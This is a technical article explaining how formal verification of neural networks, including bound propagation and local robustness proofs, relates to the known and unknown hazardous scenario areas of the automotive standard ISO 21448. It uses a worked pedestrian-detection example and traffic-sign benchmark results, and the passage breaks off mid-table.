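# What formal verification of neural networks does to the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448

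## The four scenario areas and the domain of a formal proof

ISO 21448 is an international safety standard for road vehicles that rely on sensors and software to interpret their surroundings. It covers accidents in which every part of the vehicle works as built, but the vehicle still does something dangerous because its designers did not foresee a situation or its technology could not cope with one. The absence of unreasonable risk from such causes is called safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. To argue that a vehicle has it, developers sort driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they know of the scenario and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in it. They must then show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low.

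A neural network is a mathematical function with many fitted parameters. In a car, it may turn a camera image into a list of objects or a steering angle. Testers can run the network on only a finite sample of inputs. Formal verification, a method from computer science, proves that the output meets a stated requirement for every input in a declared set, including inputs that nobody has ever recorded. ISO 21448 classifies road scenarios, whereas a proof covers network inputs, so the proof's value against unknown scenarios depends on how the two sets relate.

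### Hazards without faults

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published the first edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, to replace a 2019 specification. The standard complements ISO 26262, an older series on functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed memory chip or a programming mistake. It assumes that a function is safe as long as the vehicle carries it out as intended, and ISO 21448 covers the cases where this assumption is wrong.

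Such cases are common in systems that have to sense the world. ISO lists causes such as a function that cannot perceive the environment correctly and an algorithm that is not robust to variations in sensor input, and it notes that these are particularly relevant to machine learning. When a network fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, the code usually runs as written, but the fitted parameters give the wrong output for that image. This could be called a systematic fault, as ISO acknowledges, but the measures against it are different enough to need their own standard.

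The standard applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from Level 1, where the system shares steering or speed control with the driver, to Level 5, where it drives everywhere. The standard excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse of a feature, and direct harm from the technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar beam. It also excludes airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have methods they trust.

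### From low sun to a collision

An example helps explain the vocabulary of ISO 21448. A car with a driving assistant is travelling on a highway. A forward camera feeds images to a neural network that detects other vehicles. Traffic has stopped ahead, and the sun is low behind it. Glare washes out much of the image, so the network detects no vehicles and the car keeps its speed.

The low sun is the triggering condition, a condition of the scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It activates a functional insufficiency, here the limited ability of the camera and network to detect a vehicle against glare. The missed detection is an output insufficiency, ISO's term for the result when a condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system. Driving on toward the queue is hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle, and the hazard is the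 potential source of harm that this behaviour creates. Harm follows only if nobody gains control in time, as an attentive driver might by braking. ISO classes falling asleep at the wheel as indirect misuse, because it removes this chance to prevent harm but does not cause the hazardous behaviour.

If the car also has a radar that can trigger the brakes on its own, the camera's weakness leads to hazardous behaviour only when the radar misses the queue as well. The weakness is then a multiple-point functional insufficiency; without the radar, it would be a single-point one. A theorem about the network covers only one element in this chain, so it can't establish that the car is safe, which also depends on whether the radar makes up for a wrong detection and whether the car brakes in time after a correct one.

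Low sun can expose either of the two kinds of functional insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range. If the system is required to detect a stopped car at 100 metres whatever the height of the sun, and the camera cannot do this, its performance is insufficient. An insufficiency of specification lies in the requirements, which may be incomplete. If their writers considered only a sun more than 15 degrees above the horizon, the car may satisfy every requirement and still crash when the sun is lower. One of ISO's examples is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because its specification omitted the sign.

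This distinction matters for verification, which compares a system with its requirements. Verification can show that a network fails a requirement, but it has nothing to check the network against where a requirement is missing. Under ISO 21448, an insufficiency of specification can also occur in requirements that engineers derive from the specification or from later analyses. On that reading, it can also occur in the mathematical statement that an engineer gives to a verifier. If that statement omits something the car needs, a successful proof does not correct the omission.

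### The four areas

The two questions, known or unknown and hazardous or not, give four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on how the vehicle behaves in it, and whether it is known depends on what the developers know at the time. A change in either can move the scenario to another area. When a test driver first runs into the low-sun problem, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, although the car behaves no better. When engineers add a radar and show that the car now brakes, the scenario moves to Area 1. A scenario can also become hazardous, because retraining a network can break behaviour that used to be fine, and nobody may notice for a while.

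Clause 10 of the standard covers known scenarios, from verifying sensing, the planning algorithm, actuation and the integrated system to evaluating the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios. The link to the areas is clearest in the headings of the consultation draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), which assign Clause 10 to Area 2 and Clause 11 to Area 3.

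Developers have to bound the risk from Area 3 without knowing which scenarios it contains. They first set an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. ISO's example is a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. They then choose a validation target, a value used to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a given number of hours of endurance driving without hazardous behaviour. This evaluation does not require a description of the hazardous scenarios, provided the test driving resembles real driving closely enough to encounter them at their natural rate.

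Clause 13, new in the 2022 edition, covers the period after customers start using the function. It sets out topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. A fleet on the road drives far more than any test programme, so some Area 3 scenarios will first be discovered on the road.

ISO's introduction lists examples of verification and validation measures, including technical reviews, test cases with high coverage of relevant scenarios, injection of potential triggering conditions, software- or hardware-in-the-loop tests, long-term driving, test tracks and simulation. It does not list mathematical proof. A proof about a perception network is closest in subject to the sensing verification in Clause 10, which covers known scenarios. It is much less obvious that such a proof can count as evidence under Clause 11, where the developer has to say something about scenarios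 that nobody has described.

### What a verifier can return

The guidance on using proofs for this purpose is in a different document, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is not specific to cars. In the process it describes, an engineer first writes a formal model that captures all possible behaviours of the system, then states a requirement mathematically, and then runs a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement.

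The requirement in the second step is the property. Write *f* for the network, *X* for the declared set of inputs and *Y* for the set of acceptable outputs. The property is then:

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*.

For a steering network, *X* might be all images within some small distance of a recorded one, and *Y* all steering angles within two degrees of the correct angle. The verifier returns one of three results: a proof that the property holds for every input in *X*, a counterexample (a particular input in *X* for which the property fails), or an inconclusive result.

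A verifier can finish without an answer even when the property it is checking is true. Suppose a small network takes an input *x* from 0 to 1, two hidden units each pass *x* on unchanged, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, so the property "the output never exceeds 0.5" is true. A simple verifier tracks the range of each unit but does not track that the two units are always equal. It computes a range of 0 to 1 for each hidden unit, and therefore a range of −1 to 1 for the output. That range includes values above 0.5, so the verifier cannot confirm the property, but it has no counterexample either. If the input range is split at 0.5 and each half is checked separately, the computed output range is −0.5 to 0.5 in both cases, which proves the property.

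Real verifiers use much tighter bounds, but more splitting also makes them more precise and slower, and they can run out of time on large networks. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence that the network is unsafe, and it does not move any scenario from one area to another.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3 to the power 3,072 possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. One successful proof covers all of them, while a test campaign could run only a tiny fraction.

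Two limits apply however good the verifier is. First, a counterexample may be an image that no camera would ever produce, such as a pattern of tiny pixel changes that no weather or lens would cause, so finding one does not automatically put a road scenario into Area 2. Second, a proof holds whether the inputs in *X* occur on every journey or never, while risk, as ISO defines it, combines the probability of harm with its severity. To use the proof in an argument about residual risk, a developer needs a separate estimate of how often the car meets inputs inside *X* and of what happens outside it.

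### Domains, and local and global robustness

Everything so far depends on the choice of *X*. ISO/IEC defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a neural network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is any property that a person or a machine can distinguish, by number or by kind. In one of the document's examples, the domain of a face-recognition system has attributes such as a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of the face in view. The attributes have to be clearly defined, and in a robustness specification they should have bounds. A verifier can work with a bound such as a brightness change of at most 10%, but not with a description such as "all normal daylight".

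A proof needs a bounded domain, so a person has to choose every bound and know the right answer inside them. A stability criterion, the document's term for a test of whether the output stays the same across a domain, relies on prior information about the expected output. ISO/IEC recommends it where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout the domain. This condition is easy to meet for a picture of a stop sign under slightly different lighting, since the answer is still a stop sign. But the engineer has still described and labelled the set before the verifier runs, so the kind of variation is already known, even if individual inputs in the set may be new to everyone.

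ISO/IEC then separates local from global robustness. A local property starts from one sample in the test data. In the document's example, a network correctly classifies an image of a car, and the property is that it still outputs "car" for every version of that image rotated by up to 5 degrees. With pixel changes in place of rotations, the usual form is:

for every *x* in which no pixel value differs from the reference image *x*₀ by more than ε, the network assigns *x* the same label as *x*₀.

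The small number ε determines how large the set is. Local properties are the more common choice because they are easier to specify. ISO/IEC also states their drawback, which is that the guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset. A proof around one photograph of a stop sign does not establish how the network handles another photograph of the same sign taken a metre further along the road. Proofs for a thousand photographs would still cover only the small neighbourhood around each one.

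A global property holds over all possible inputs, which is much closer to what a safety engineer would want. It is practical where each input number means something. ISO/IEC's example is collision avoidance for aircraft, where the engineer can specify the valid values of each input feature expected in operation. A single pixel value in a camera image has no such meaning, and nobody can write down bounds on 3,072 pixel values that admit every picture of a road and exclude everything else. ISO/IEC acknowledges that meaningful input values are harder to define in such settings. For the weather and lighting that a self-driving car meets, it suggests verifying against proxy specifications, which are mathematical approximations of the real change. For example, a formula that brightens part of an image can represent the effect of the sun. The proof then holds for the formula, but verification cannot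 show whether the formula resembles real sunlight, which has to be checked empirically.

A verified domain is always a set of images or other inputs, and there is no simple table for converting such a set into a set of scenarios. In ISO's definition, a scene is a snapshot of the environment with everything in it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. What the vehicle perceives is, in the standard's words, an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". Two different scenes can give nearly the same image, for example when glare hides a car in one and the other has no car. One scene can also give many images, depending on exposure, dirt on the lens and vibration.

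### The input space of an AI system

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification (PAS) that connects the two descriptions by extending the concepts of ISO 21448 to functional insufficiencies in AI systems. An AI system here is an item or element that uses one or more AI models, according to the definition that *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) quotes in a discussion of automated driving. Hazard analysis stays at the level of the vehicle, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The AI system's developers receive safety requirements from the level above and refine them.

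*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the definition of the input space among the recommended sources of AI safety requirements, together with the functional requirements, the allocated safety requirements, safety analyses and any functional insufficiencies found in operation. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025) describes the input space of a traffic sign detection network in two ways. The semantic input space is the environment in which the vehicle must operate safely, and it follows the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving function is designed to work. The syntactic input space is the form of the data the network receives, such as the size and resolution of the images. ISO 21448's scenarios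 fall under the semantic description, but the domain given to a verifier must be expressed in syntactic terms.

Hawkins makes the semantic description concrete with what he calls a simplified list of features. It has four levels each of rain and fog, glare that is either absent or at an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees, and three levels each of ambient light, sign obscuration and sign damage. These give 1,728 combinations, and one of his data requirements is to include samples of every viable one. The list is a serious attempt to specify what the network will face, but unknown conditions can remain. Glare at 15 degrees falls between two listed angles, and snow is not on the list.

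ISO/PAS 8800 takes into account that a network may not handle the whole input space. In Hawkins's restatement of its requirements, developers must identify whether the AI system falls short of its safety requirements or meets them only in part of the input space, and report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. They must also record the known insufficiencies and the corresponding subdomains of the input space. The surrounding system can then compensate, for instance by slowing the car down or relying on another sensor. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating battery charge, notes that developers may need to adjust requirements that the AI system cannot meet, both during development and in operation. Adjusting a requirement is reasonable if something else in the vehicle provides the lost protection, but otherwise it only turns a performance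 insufficiency into an insufficiency of specification.

A formal result fits this reporting duty well because it comes with an explicit boundary. In Hawkins's example, the network had to reach a mean average precision, a combined score for finding and locating signs, of at least 0.90. He used DeepCert, a method that supplies both test and formal verification evidence, and the chosen model met the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5, with synthetic haze standing in for fog. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers would have to report thicker haze as a part of the input space where the requirement does not hold, which makes the hazard there a known one. The evidence below 0.5 is weaker than showing that a property holds for every image, because mean average precision is an average over a set of images and a score of 0.90 allows the network to miss some signs.

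Both automotive documents are under revision. Work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to the project entry in *Road vehicles* from DIN, the German standards body. ISO's record for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows a working draft under study since 3 July 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has had the status "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. ISO abandoned two proposals for revised specifications, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full International Standard on much the same subject. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is for definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is for general requirements.

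## A worked example of what a proof moves between the areas

Whether a proof reduces the number of unknown hazardous scenarios depends on what "unknown" means, and people who work with ISO 21448 use the word in at least two ways. On the identification reading (a), a scenario is unknown if nobody has identified it. On the response reading (b), it is also unknown if somebody has identified it but nobody knows how the system responds. If a developer lists "pedestrian in thick fog" but never tests the car in fog, that scenario is known on the identification reading but unknown on the response reading.

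### Which reading the standard supports

The text mostly supports the identification reading. ISO calls a condition a "potential" triggering condition when somebody has identified it but its effect is still open. It becomes a triggering condition once developers establish that it can start a hazardous reaction. *ISO 21434 之 标准解读* is a set of Chinese-language notes that follows ISO 21448, although its title carries the number of a cybersecurity standard. It reproduces an objective from Clause 10 that requires developers to evaluate whether the potentially hazardous scenarios they have identified are hazardous. Clause 10 covers known scenarios, so a scenario counts as known before anyone has settled whether the car can handle it. The notes are a weak source, but the objective fits ISO's vocabulary.

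A change in the standard's wording also suggests that a scenario stops being unknown when somebody identifies it. The consultation draft (ISO, 2021) listed "previously unknown hazardous scenarios" among the reasons to modify a vehicle. In the final text, the same example refers to hazardous scenarios "identified during the SOTIF activities".

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) reports that Clause 11 includes a search for unknown scenarios by varying scenario parameters, systematically or at random. This passage is harder to fit because anyone who varies fog density has already identified fog, yet the scenarios found this way still count as unknown.

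It is unclear how finely a developer has to identify a scenario for it to count as known. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) separates logical scenarios, which give ranges of values, from concrete scenarios, which fix every value. In its example of a logical scenario, a vehicle drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. One concrete scenario within it has the vehicle at 43 km/h and the pedestrian at 5 km/h. A developer could know the ranges without knowing every scenario inside them. The specification that ISO 21448 replaced (ISO, 2019) allowed for this by stating that one use case can include both known and unknown scenarios.

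Other papers use "unknown" differently again. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as its example of the unsafe unknown, and inputs from outside the operational design domain as its example of the unsafe known. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) instead treats driving in surroundings too unlike the training data as an identified hazard that can be mitigated. The same foggy image could therefore be unknown in the first paper and part of a known problem in the second.

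*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) is closer to the identification reading, because developers add novel triggering conditions to a probabilistic model and then retest them. *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios* (Singh, van Hassel and colleagues, 2024) selects unknown scenarios using a proprietary score for "unexpectedness". *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) refers to scenarios "unknown to the control design", which leaves open whether the engineers know of them. Two teams can therefore both report reducing the unknown area but mean different things by it.

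### Scenarios, inputs and the verified domain

A little set notation makes it possible to say exactly what a proof does under either reading:

- *S* is the set of scenarios that the car can meet in its operational design domain.
- *K* is the set of known scenarios.
- *H* is the set of scenarios in which the present car behaves hazardously.
- σ is the sensor map. For a scenario *s*, σ(*s*) is the set of all inputs that the network may receive during *s*.
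- *V* is the verified domain, the set of inputs for which a proof has succeeded.

Area 1 is then the part of *K* outside *H*, and Area 2 is the part of *K* inside *H*. Area 3 is the part of *H* outside *K*, and Area 4 is everything else in *S*.

*H* is less precisely defined than its notation suggests. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions use the term. They propose defining it as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard, which is precise enough here. *H* is specific to the car as it is now, so changing the network's parameters can change *H* even if the roads stay the same.

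A proof covers a scenario *s* only if two conditions hold. First, σ(*s*) must lie entirely in *V*. If a pedestrian takes four seconds to cross and the camera records 30 images a second, all 120 images have to be in the verified domain. The car may well cope with one missed image, but showing this would require an argument about the software that tracks objects over time, which the proof does not include.

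The second condition is that the property, if it holds for those inputs, rules out hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle. A correct detection is not enough if the car brakes too late. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that analysing the AI component alone may miss risks from its interaction with the rest of the system. The required output must also be the right one for the scenario. When glare makes a stopped car look like an empty road, a proof that the network outputs "no vehicle" can be valid while the scenario is still hazardous.

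Let *C* be the set of scenarios that meet both conditions. No scenario in *C* can be hazardous. For a system that reads only a few numbers, such as distance and closing speed, *V* can equal the whole operating envelope. Mohseni and colleagues note that shallow and linear models of low-dimensional sensor data avoid the difficulties of verifying deep networks.

### What each result moves

Verification can do the most under the response reading, so the example starts there, with a scenario whose outcome nobody knows. It assumes that all the scenario's inputs lie in the set given to the verifier and that the property is strong enough to rule out a hazard.

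If the verifier returns a proof, the scenario moves from Area 4 to Area 1. It cannot have come from Area 3, because in a hazardous scenario the property would fail for at least one input and no proof would exist.

When the verifier returns a counterexample, a scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 if a real scenario can produce that input and the car then behaves hazardously. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) covers methods that search for counterexamples for this purpose. According to the review, these methods need a model of traffic and weather that is sophisticated enough to reflect reality but simple enough to compute with.

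An inconclusive result moves nothing.

*H* stays the same in all three cases because the verifier analyses the network without changing its parameters. A proof therefore cannot make a hazardous scenario safe, but it can lower the upper bound on Area 3. Before the proof, any scenario with an unknown outcome might be hazardous. The proof rules this out for the scenarios it covers, so the number of scenarios in Area 3 is at most the number outside both *K* and *C*. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) sets a similar aim for scenario validation: to minimise the area in which unknown hazardous scenarios "could appear". That area can shrink a great deal while the number of hazardous scenarios stays the same.

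Shrinking *H* requires changing the car. ISO's 2019 specification allowed engineers to move a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1 by improving or restricting the function. Henriksson and colleagues call this step hazard mitigation, and they call the earlier step from Area 3 to Area 2 hazard identification. Neither source includes the move from Area 4 to Area 1 that a successful proof makes. The 2019 specification included Area 4 only for completeness.

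### Ten thousand pedestrian encounters

This example and its numbers are invented. A car meets pedestrians 10,000 times. An engineer describes the camera images by two values, fog density and contrast, and chooses a rectangle of values for the verifier to cover. The property to verify is that the network detects the pedestrian. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the engineer's fog formula reproduces the real images perfectly when only fog and contrast vary, and the car always stops in time after a detection.

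| Group | Encounters | Hazardous at the start | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the rectangle | 8,700 | 20 | 0.23% |
| Same fog and contrast values, plus a wet-road reflection | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Fog or contrast outside the rectangle | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |

The 300 encounters with reflections have fog and contrast values inside the rectangle, but their images are outside *V*. The formula builds images from only those two values, and no combination of them produces the bright streak on the road, a feature nobody has modelled.

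On the response reading, all 10,000 encounters start out unknown, since nobody has run the network on any of them. The verifier's first run fails to prove the property and returns a counterexample. Repeated runs find all 20 hazardous encounters in the rectangle. The team then retrains the network and tests it on those 20, and it now detects every pedestrian. Finally, the verifier proves the property for the whole rectangle. Bensalem and colleagues recommend a similar order, in which engineers first search for failures and improve the model, and use formal verification only when the search finds no more errors.

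| Stage | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Upper bound on Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before verification | 0 | 0 | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |
| After the counterexamples | 0 | 20 | 40 | 9,940 | 9,980 |
| After the repair and rerun | 20 | 0 | 40 | 9,940 | 9,980 |
| After the proof | 8,700 | 0 | 40 | 1,260 | 1,300 |

The counterexamples take 20 encounters out of Area 3, and the repair makes them safe. The proof then moves 8,680 encounters from Area 4 to Area 1, which lowers the upper bound from 9,980 to 1,300, or 13% of all encounters. The number of hazardous encounters stays at 40.

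If the network had been correct throughout the rectangle from the beginning, the proof would have had the same effect on the bound, but the number of hazardous encounters would have stayed at 40. The developer would still have gone from knowing nothing to having a proof for 87% of the encounters. If the team had found the 20 failures and sold the car without repairing them, all 60 hazardous encounters would have remained.

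The 13% is a share of encounters and a poor measure of risk. The areas in ISO 21448 have the same limitation. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it. The example accounts for probability by counting encounters as they occur on the road. Bensalem and colleagues generalize this with an operational profile, which gives each input *x* a probability O(*x*). The network's error is the sum of O(*x*) over all inputs it gets wrong. If each encounter is one input with probability 1/10,000, the error falls from 0.006 to 0.004. This measure still leaves out severity. If cars drive faster on the roads where reflections occur, those 15 encounters could account for most of the remaining harm.

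Retraining may also have side effects, because it changes parameters that the network uses for every image, including images outside *V*. It might happen to fix some of the 40 remaining failures, but the procedure gives the developer no reason to count on that. It might also break detection in 30 of the other encounters outside the rectangle. The proof would still succeed, but the car would then have 70 hazardous encounters, ten more than before verification. The developer therefore can't plan on fewer than 40 hazardous encounters, and even planning on 40 requires evidence from outside the rectangle.

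For the same reason, a proof about a network's old parameters does not apply after retraining, so the verifier has to run again each time. Zhao and colleagues, who review methods for motion control, rate formal methods as the easiest to repeat after an update, because the proof often needs only a minor change. They leave open whether every software update needs a new round of regression tests.

### When the developer does not know about reflections

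The 13% comes from a table that no real developer has. Birkemeyer and colleagues found no method in ISO 21448 for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. A developer who has never thought about reflections would measure fog and contrast in all 10,000 encounters, find 9,000 inside the rectangle, and report that 10% are unproven.

The difference of three percentage points is those 300 encounters, which contain 15 of the 40 that are still hazardous. If the developer now tested the car in the 1,000 encounters outside the rectangle and found the 25 failures there, the developer would report 25 remaining hazardous encounters when there are 40.

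Putze and colleagues give an inequality that shows where this argument breaks. They bound the probability of a harm by a sum over all known combinations of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E*:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(*T*) · P(*B* | *T*) · P(*E* | *B*, *T*) · P(harm | *E*, *B*, *T*)

The inequality rests on the openly stated assumption that harm occurs only through combinations somebody has identified. In the example, each term needs only the first two factors. Encounters outside the rectangle contribute 0.10 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to the probability of hazardous behaviour. Reflections contribute 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, but the developer's sum omits them. The developer therefore presents 0.0025 as an upper bound, although the true value is 0.004.

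Suppose the developer restricts the function by switching it off whenever fog or contrast leaves the rectangle. This is a legitimate measure, and it removes 25 hazardous encounters. Of the 9,000 encounters that remain, 300 have no proof, although the developer's chart shows a proof for every one. The car still behaves hazardously in 15 of those 300, or one in 600 of all remaining encounters.

Coverage ratios have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing the number of different tests verified safe by the minimum number of tests that the operational design domain requires. If someone calculates that minimum from fog and contrast alone, the ratio can reach 1 without any test on a reflective road.

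More runs of the verifier would not help, because it checks only images that the formula can generate. Random sampling does better. In 1,000 encounters drawn at random from real traffic, the chance of meeting at least one of the hazardous reflections is about 78%. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that sampling-based methods are better at discovering unknown unsafe scenarios, but they add that the samples usually come from a single simulation environment. If the simulator does not render reflections on wet roads, no sample from it will contain one. How much road testing a proof can replace is a separate calculation that depends on the acceptance criterion.

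### The verdict under each reading

Whether this exercise reduced the unknown hazardous area depends on which of the two readings is used. On the identification reading, the developer already knew about the 8,700 encounters in the rectangle, having described them to the verifier, and about the 1,000 outside it, having reported them as unproven. Only the 300 with reflections were unknown.

| | Area 3 before | Area 3 after | All unknown before | All unknown after |
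|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification reading (a) | 15 | 15 | 300 | 300 |
| Response reading (b) | 60 | 40 | 10,000 | 1,300 |

On the response reading, the work cut Area 3 by a third and removed most of the uncertainty. The identification reading has better support in the standard, and on that reading Area 3 did not change. The benefit was in Area 2, where the repair cut the number of encounters from 45 to 25, and the proof then gave the 8,700 known encounters a stronger guarantee than tests could. If a developer must identify each concrete scenario separately, almost everything starts as unknown, and Area 3 falls from 60 to 40, as on the response reading.

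A proof can cover a scenario that nobody has identified if the scenario produces inputs inside *V*. Suppose smoke from a burning field gives the camera exactly the same images as fog. If those images lie in *V* and the car can brake normally, the proof covers pedestrians in smoke even though no engineer has thought of smoke. The scenario stays in Area 4 because it is still unidentified, but the proof excludes it from Area 3. To claim credit for such cases, a developer would need to know how often ordinary driving produces inputs inside *V*, which means checking which recorded images lie in *V*. As the reflections show, two measured values for fog and contrast are not enough to determine this.

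## Proofs around single images: traffic-sign classifiers

Most published proofs about image networks are of the local kind in ISO/IEC 24029-2, which show that small changes to the pixels of one photograph don't change the label the network gives it. They cover a much smaller range of driving conditions than the fog rectangle in the worked example. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) also calls local robustness "stability", which is a good name because the label that stays the same may be wrong.

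### The pixel ball

A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 brightness values, usually between 0 and 255. The verifier receives the set of all images in which no value differs from the photograph's by more than a radius ε:

B(*x*₀, ε) = all images *x* with |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*.

Mathematicians call this set a ball, although with this measure of distance it is shaped like a box. Papers often rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps. The values can change independently, so one pixel can get lighter while its neighbour gets darker.

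The property has a looser version, in which the label must match the network's own answer for the photograph, and a stricter one, in which it must match the true label that a person supplied. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a comparison of training methods, uses the stricter version and defines certified accuracy as the share of a test set for which a verifier can prove it.

In both versions the verifier uses a margin, which is the score of the required label minus the highest score of any other label. If the margin stays above zero throughout the ball, the label never changes.

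### Bound propagation with two neurons

Verifiers find the lowest possible margin by bound propagation, which carries ranges of values through the network layer by layer. In a two-pixel example, the image has *p* = 60 and *q* = 40, and the radius is 10. The first neuron computes *p* + *q* and the second computes *p* − *q*. Each then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The margin is the first neuron's output minus the second's, minus 48.

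| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 50 | 70 |
| *q* | 30 | 50 |
| First neuron | 80 | 120 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 40 |
| Margin | −8 | 72 |

The lower bound on the margin is 80 − 40 − 48 = −8, so the verifier cannot confirm the label. But neither neuron receives a negative number here, so the true margin simplifies to 2*q* − 48, which ranges from 12 to 52. The bound is too low because it combines a first neuron at 80, which needs *p* = 50, with a second neuron at 40, which needs *p* = 70.

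Errors of this kind only widen the range. At each step, the computed range contains every value the quantity can take, and usually some it can't. The final range therefore contains every true margin, so a lower bound above zero is a valid proof.

Better verifiers track formulas as well as ranges, which here gives the exact lowest margin, 12. At a radius of 15, they also have to approximate the ReLU, because *p* − *q* now runs from −10 to 50 and the ReLU bends at zero. The verifier replaces the ReLU with a straight line above it, from 0 at −10 to 50 at 50. This gives a lowest margin of −3, while the true one is 2. The verifier closes the gap by treating positive and negative values of *p* − *q* separately. If *p* − *q* is positive, the margin is 2*q* − 48, which is at least 2. If it is negative, the second neuron gives 0 and the margin is at least 22. The margin is above zero in both cases,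 so the label holds.

This splitting is called branch and bound, and the number of cases can double with every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the year's best tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

In theory, the bounds are guaranteed never to be too narrow, but software can still compute them incorrectly. The organizers penalized eight of the thirteen tools for at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, and the winner was penalized once. One of the organizers' long-term goals is to require each tool to output a proof that can be checked separately.

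### What verifiers achieve on image networks

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 30 sets.

One set, from Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timişoara, covers traffic signs. Its three networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters and sort photographs into 43 German sign classes. Nearly all the parameters can only be +1 or −1, which suits cheap, low-power hardware. For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan drew three test photographs at random and built five balls around each, with radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The radii are presumably in brightness steps, since on a scale from 0 to 1 a radius of 1 would include every image. The tools had up to 480 seconds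 per ball.

No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 balls. Together the tools refuted 36 and left 9 unresolved. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found all 36 counterexamples, 34 of them in under six seconds. Eight of the nine unresolved balls come first in their group of five, so if the numbering follows the radius, they probably have radius 1. These results are still progress, since *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reported that no tool in the 2022 competition could handle these networks at all. Bound propagation has difficulty with arithmetic that jumps between +1 and −1, which may explain some of the missing proofs, but the 36 counterexamples are still valid.

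Networks do much better if their developers train them to be provable. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cars and birds, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The first two columns of percentages follow from the published figures by subtraction.

| Network and radius | Wrong on the photograph itself | Refuted | Proved | Unresolved |
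|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.5% | 10.9% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 14.6% | 10.8% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.8% | 20.4% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
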